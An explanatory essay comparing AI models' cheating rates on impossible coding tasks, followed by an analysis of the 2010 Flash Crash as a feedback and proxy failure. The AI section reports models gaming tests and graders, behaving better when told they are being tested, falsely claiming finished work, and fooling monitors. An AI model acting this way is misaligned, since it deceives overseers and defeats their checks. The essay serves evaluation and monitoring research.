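Anthropic has tested several models on programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. On ordinary benchmarks, a model that programs better may cheat less because it gets stuck less often, but every model gets stuck on these tasks. Each model attempted them with and without an instruction not to cheat. The first two rows below come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results, and the third from the website All Things How.

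| Model | No instruction | Instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6 without the instruction, but only a third as often with it. The instruction reduced Opus 4.7's cheating rate from 45% to 12.5%. This fall must come mainly from a lower propensity to cheat, because one sentence in a prompt does not make a model worse at finding exploits.

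The smaller differences may be chance. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per model. If so, the gap between 45% and 37.5% would be only 18 attempts against 15. The gap between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the instruction would be 15 against 5, which is less likely to be chance.

Anthropic ran a similar test in which the models operated a computer through its screen. Mythos Preview cheated in 13.3% of cases without the instruction not to cheat and 3.8% with it. Opus 4.6 cheated in 24.0% of cases without the instruction and 31.6% with it, so telling a model not to cheat doesn't always help. Mythos Preview was the more capable model, and it cheated less in all four comparisons.

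Anthropic reported further progress in September. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described the model as a major step up from Opus 5 and much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it had been given. Anthropic had also widened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. However, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the company's tests of agents.

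### Comparisons across developers

Opus 5.5 also had a low rate in outside testing. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built a benchmark called CheatBench to count the shortcuts that models take. Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was next at 39%, followed by Gemini and DeepSeek at 75% and Grok at 78%.

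Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reported the results of tests that the security company Gray Swan ran on models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used exploits in 0.8% of cases, Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's later Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In June, an OpenAI model had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in its tests. By the end of the year, another OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's comparison. The two tests are too different to show how much OpenAI improved, but the later result is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheating inevitably rises with each generation.

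A single model's cheating rate also varies widely between tests. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's cases and 11% of CheatBench's. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that it cheated about 30% of the time on a third benchmark, which is still in development.

### Models that respond to being tested

Fable 5.2 did better still on that third benchmark, with an average cheating rate of about 10%. The author then checked whether the model behaved differently when it knew it was being tested, by adding one line to the prompt for a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

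| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model cheated 1.7 times as often as the newer one without the line, and more than seven times as often with it. Fable 5.2 improved on this task, but an evaluator who ran only the obvious test, with the line included, would have greatly overestimated how much.

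peralice described the research, which took a couple of days, as very tentative, and tried the extra line on only one task. The post also gave a reason to doubt the low average. On an ordinary programming task with a weak scoring system, Fable 5.2 cheated too, and it seemed to exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. The newer model may mainly have learned to avoid exploits that look like traps.

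OpenAI checked for similar awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol by measuring how often its written reasoning mentioned grading, rewards or monitoring. At equal reasoning effort, the rate was slightly higher than for GPT-5.5. It was especially high in tests with impossible coding tasks and extremely low in the simulations based on real use. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, another safety organisation, found statements about being in a test to be far less frequent from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. The two organisations used different tests and looked for different things, so both results may be right. But a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

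### Exploits that nobody detects

Every rate in these comparisons includes only detected cheating. Suppose an older model cheats in 20% of runs and a monitor catches 90% of them, which gives a detected rate of 18%. A newer model cheats in 25% of runs but hides it better, so the monitor catches only half. The detected rate falls to 12.5% even though the real rate has risen.

OpenAI's tests show that misbehaviour can become harder or easier to detect from one model to the next. On impossible coding tasks, a monitor that reads only a model's written reasoning missed more dishonest outcomes from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes. In the cases OpenAI reviewed, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning often gave no such sign, and the false claim appeared only in the final answer, which the monitor did not read. On tasks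 where an agent might destroy a user's work, the monitor did better with GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model's reasoning described planned deletions more openly. OpenAI noted that this did not necessarily mean the model destroyed more.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent to test the company's monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thought that current models, which need to reason in writing on hard tasks, would find the monitors very hard to beat. This is reassuring as long as a model's written reasoning shows what it intends to do.

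METR drew a similar conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. It was somewhat reassured that the model cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection. This makes a fall in detected misconduct hard to interpret. Training could have made the model more honest or better at concealment, and outside evaluators cannot always tell which from their tests alone.

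In August 2026, METR published a brief investigation of how agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. When agents work together, parallel effort, skill and speed can all contribute to the result, and we cannot tell from one incident how much each mattered.

Evaluators could estimate how much cheating they miss by secretly adding runs with known exploits and counting how many the monitor catches. If it catches 60% of them, a detected rate of 6% suggests a true rate of about 10%. They could also keep old records and recheck them with each new monitor, so that they don't mistake a change in the monitor for a change in the models. Neither method covers exploits that no evaluator has thought of, and a more capable model is more likely to find those.

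## The 2010 Flash Crash: a fast rule with almost no search

Each minute, the trading program at the centre of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. Unlike a capable AI agent, it could not find exploits.

US share prices collapsed that afternoon and largely recovered within about half an hour, although no economic news could explain the swing. The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in a few minutes. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

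### The sale

The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The commissions themselves took no view on its findings.

According to the staff report, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 "E-mini" futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Later research identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, so selling them protected the company against a fall in the price of the shares it owned.

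The company set an automated program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. It sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes. This was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" for the crash. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and sellers were struggling to find buyers even before the big sale began.

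Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) calculated in *The Flash Crash* that by 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini had lost 5.1% of its value in 13 minutes. Buyers' outstanding orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

### How the loop worked

The company wanted to sell without driving the price down too far. It used trading volume as a proxy for the number of contracts the market could absorb. This is often reasonable, because a busy market usually has more buyers. But on 6 May, much of the volume came from firms passing the same contracts back and forth.

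Many of these were high-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. At first they bought some of the contracts, building up a net holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. they sold about 2,000 of these, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

High-frequency traders sold many contracts to each other, which the staff report called a "hot potato" effect. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in 14 seconds just before the price reached its low, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but their combined holding changed by only about 200. Under the 9% rule, the algorithm would respond to 27,000 contracts of volume by selling roughly 2,400 more, although this trading had absorbed almost none of the selling.

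The staff report describes a loop in which the program's sales set off rapid trading, the trading raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster. A simple calculation shows how much extra trading such a loop needs. Suppose that trading unconnected with the program stays constant, and each contract the program sells leads to k further trades within the same minute. Each minute's volume is then

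unconnected trading + 0.09 × (1 + k) × the previous minute's volume.

If k is zero, the program raises total volume by about 10%. If k is 5, total volume settles at 2.2 times the volume of unconnected trading, and if k is 8, at more than five times. Once k exceeds about 10, volume keeps growing until something interrupts it.

Nobody has measured k for 6 May. Kirilenko and colleagues report that trading increased by about 14 times the size of the sale, but we cannot infer k from that figure, because a program that sells 9% of volume will sell about one contract in eleven whether or not its sales caused the other trades.

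The market's capacity to absorb selling grew far less than its trading volume. Trading per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. In the *Journal of Finance* version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and market makers (slower firms that also buy and sell throughout the day) never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the program had to sell.

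### Proxy failure or feedback failure?

On one reading, this was a proxy failure because the program met its target share of volume while the price, which mattered to the company, got worse. Its sales raised the measure without bringing in more buyers, which makes it a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms.

An engineer might object that the program only followed trading volume and was not optimising for it. On this view, the trouble came from the program's output feeding back into its input. A microphone too close to its own loudspeaker howls for the same reason, and few people would call that Goodhart's law.

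The objection is fair if Goodhart's law requires somebody to maximise a measure. The feedback reading also better describes how the sales could accelerate, but it does not explain why anyone built a program with this weakness. The proxy helps explain that, because the program's designers had relied on a link between volume and buyers that held in ordinary trading but broke under stress.

On either reading, the program did not search among alternatives. All of its damage came from repeating one action, so search skill cannot explain its part in the crash.

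Among the other participants, high-frequency traders were good at spotting when buyers at the current price were about to run out. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, on the three days before the crash, these traders made 34% of all sales in which the seller accepted a buyer's existing offer, but 55% of such sales among the last 100 contracts before a fall in price. On 6 May the second share was lower, at 39%, so an unusual show of this skill is unlikely to have caused the crash.

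### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points in either direction. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then held an auction to set a new starting price.

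The staff report says that prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The damage continued elsewhere for a time. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below earlier levels.

Nobody repaired the program during the pause. It sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts in its last six or seven minutes, at about 6,000 a minute, compared with an average of about 2,600 a minute before the pause. The price rose during those minutes, even though the program was selling more than twice as fast as it had during the fall.

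The main difference between the fall and the recovery was the amount of buying. Kirilenko and colleagues counted traders who ended the day having mostly bought or mostly sold. During the fall, the sellers in this group sold a net 83,599 contracts, while the buyers bought only 49,665. During the recovery, the two sides almost matched, at 110,177 sold and 110,369 bought. Whether a sale is too fast depends on how quickly buyers arrive, much as the effect of an optimiser's speed depends on how fast its overseer is.

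It is less certain whether the pause brought the buyers back. Kirilenko and colleagues credit it with interrupting the fall and recommend more use of short pauses followed by auctions. But Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, found that prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed.

Aldrich and colleagues offer another possible explanation. For about three and a half minutes, some trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been reported late without being labelled as late, so old prices were mixed with current ones. Trading programs may have withdrawn because they could not distinguish current prices from old ones, and returned when the confusion ended. If so, the pause may have helped only by giving the reports time to catch up. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, since the late reports could equally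 have been a symptom of the rapid trading.

### Disputes over the cause

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency trading, which many people blamed for the crash, made it worse but did not start it. They examined trades by more than 15,000 accounts. Among the accounts that kept their holdings small, they classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. These traders adjusted their holdings to price changes in much the same way during the fall as on the three days before. Behaviour that was harmless in a calm market may therefore have done damage in a fragile one, without any change in the traders' programs.

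The data are confidential, so other researchers probably cannot check the results. The regulators' staff also based part of their account on an early version of the same paper, so its agreement with the paper is not independent confirmation.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry were not convinced by the official account. One dispute is about how the program sold. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the program only placed orders that waited for a buyer, which would have put less direct pressure on the price. Menkveld and Yueshen, two researchers who had data from the seller, found that half of its orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best price available.

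In 2015 US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing orders while intending to cancel them, to mislead other traders. The CFTC alleged that his orders on the day of the crash put $170 million to over $200 million of downward pressure on the price, and at one point made up 20% to 29% of all outstanding sell orders.

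Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. Using data from 34 trading days, they estimated how prices moved after sell orders built up about as far from the current price as he usually placed his. Orders totalling 2,400 contracts, his typical amount, were followed by a fall of about 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of 1%) over the next five seconds. During the crash, the E-mini fell by about 500 basis points. Because the estimate is an average over mostly normal days, it may understate the effect of such orders in a market close to breaking down, and they accept that they cannot rule out a role for Sarao.

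They considered the staff report's explanation sufficient, and built a small simulation to show that the explanation could work. In it, two high-frequency traders follow a fixed rule. If the price has dropped by at least two ticks (the smallest price steps) over two periods, they sell to everyone bidding the best price, then offer to buy one tick lower. A third agent represents everybody else, and trades or places orders at random.

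| Share of turns taken by everybody else | Crashes without the large sale | Crashes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |

The simulated traders do not search or learn, so the model supports the view that simple rules can produce a crash. But it represents the large sale as a constant bias towards selling that does not respond to volume, so the simulated crashes happen without the feedback loop between volume and selling described in the staff report. In the simulations, the absence of ordinary buyers and sellers matters more than the large sale.

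### The same trader's slower sale

The best evidence about the speed of the sale comes from a sale of similar size that, according to the CFTC and SEC staffs, the same company had made within the previous year. That sale did not cause a crash. The company took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, so it sold at most about 250 a minute, compared with an average of 3,750 on 6 May.

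The two sales differed in method and market conditions as well as speed, so comparing them doesn't show that selling 15 times as fast caused the harm. For the earlier sale, the company combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. This method allowed it to sell less when the price fell, so it might have prevented a crash even at a higher speed.

A fairer comparison would keep the same program and change only its target percentage of trading volume. At 1% instead of 9%, the sale on 6 May would have taken about three hours if trading had stayed just as heavy, and longer if it had not. Buyers would have had more time to arrive, and each sale would have added less to the loop. Nobody has run this test, and that afternoon can't be repeated with a slower program.

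The crash still makes it plausible that speed can do harm without search, if an optimiser's own actions raise its proxy and correction comes more slowly. But a single event with several plausible causes can't show how common such failures are, or how much of the crash a slower sale would have prevented.
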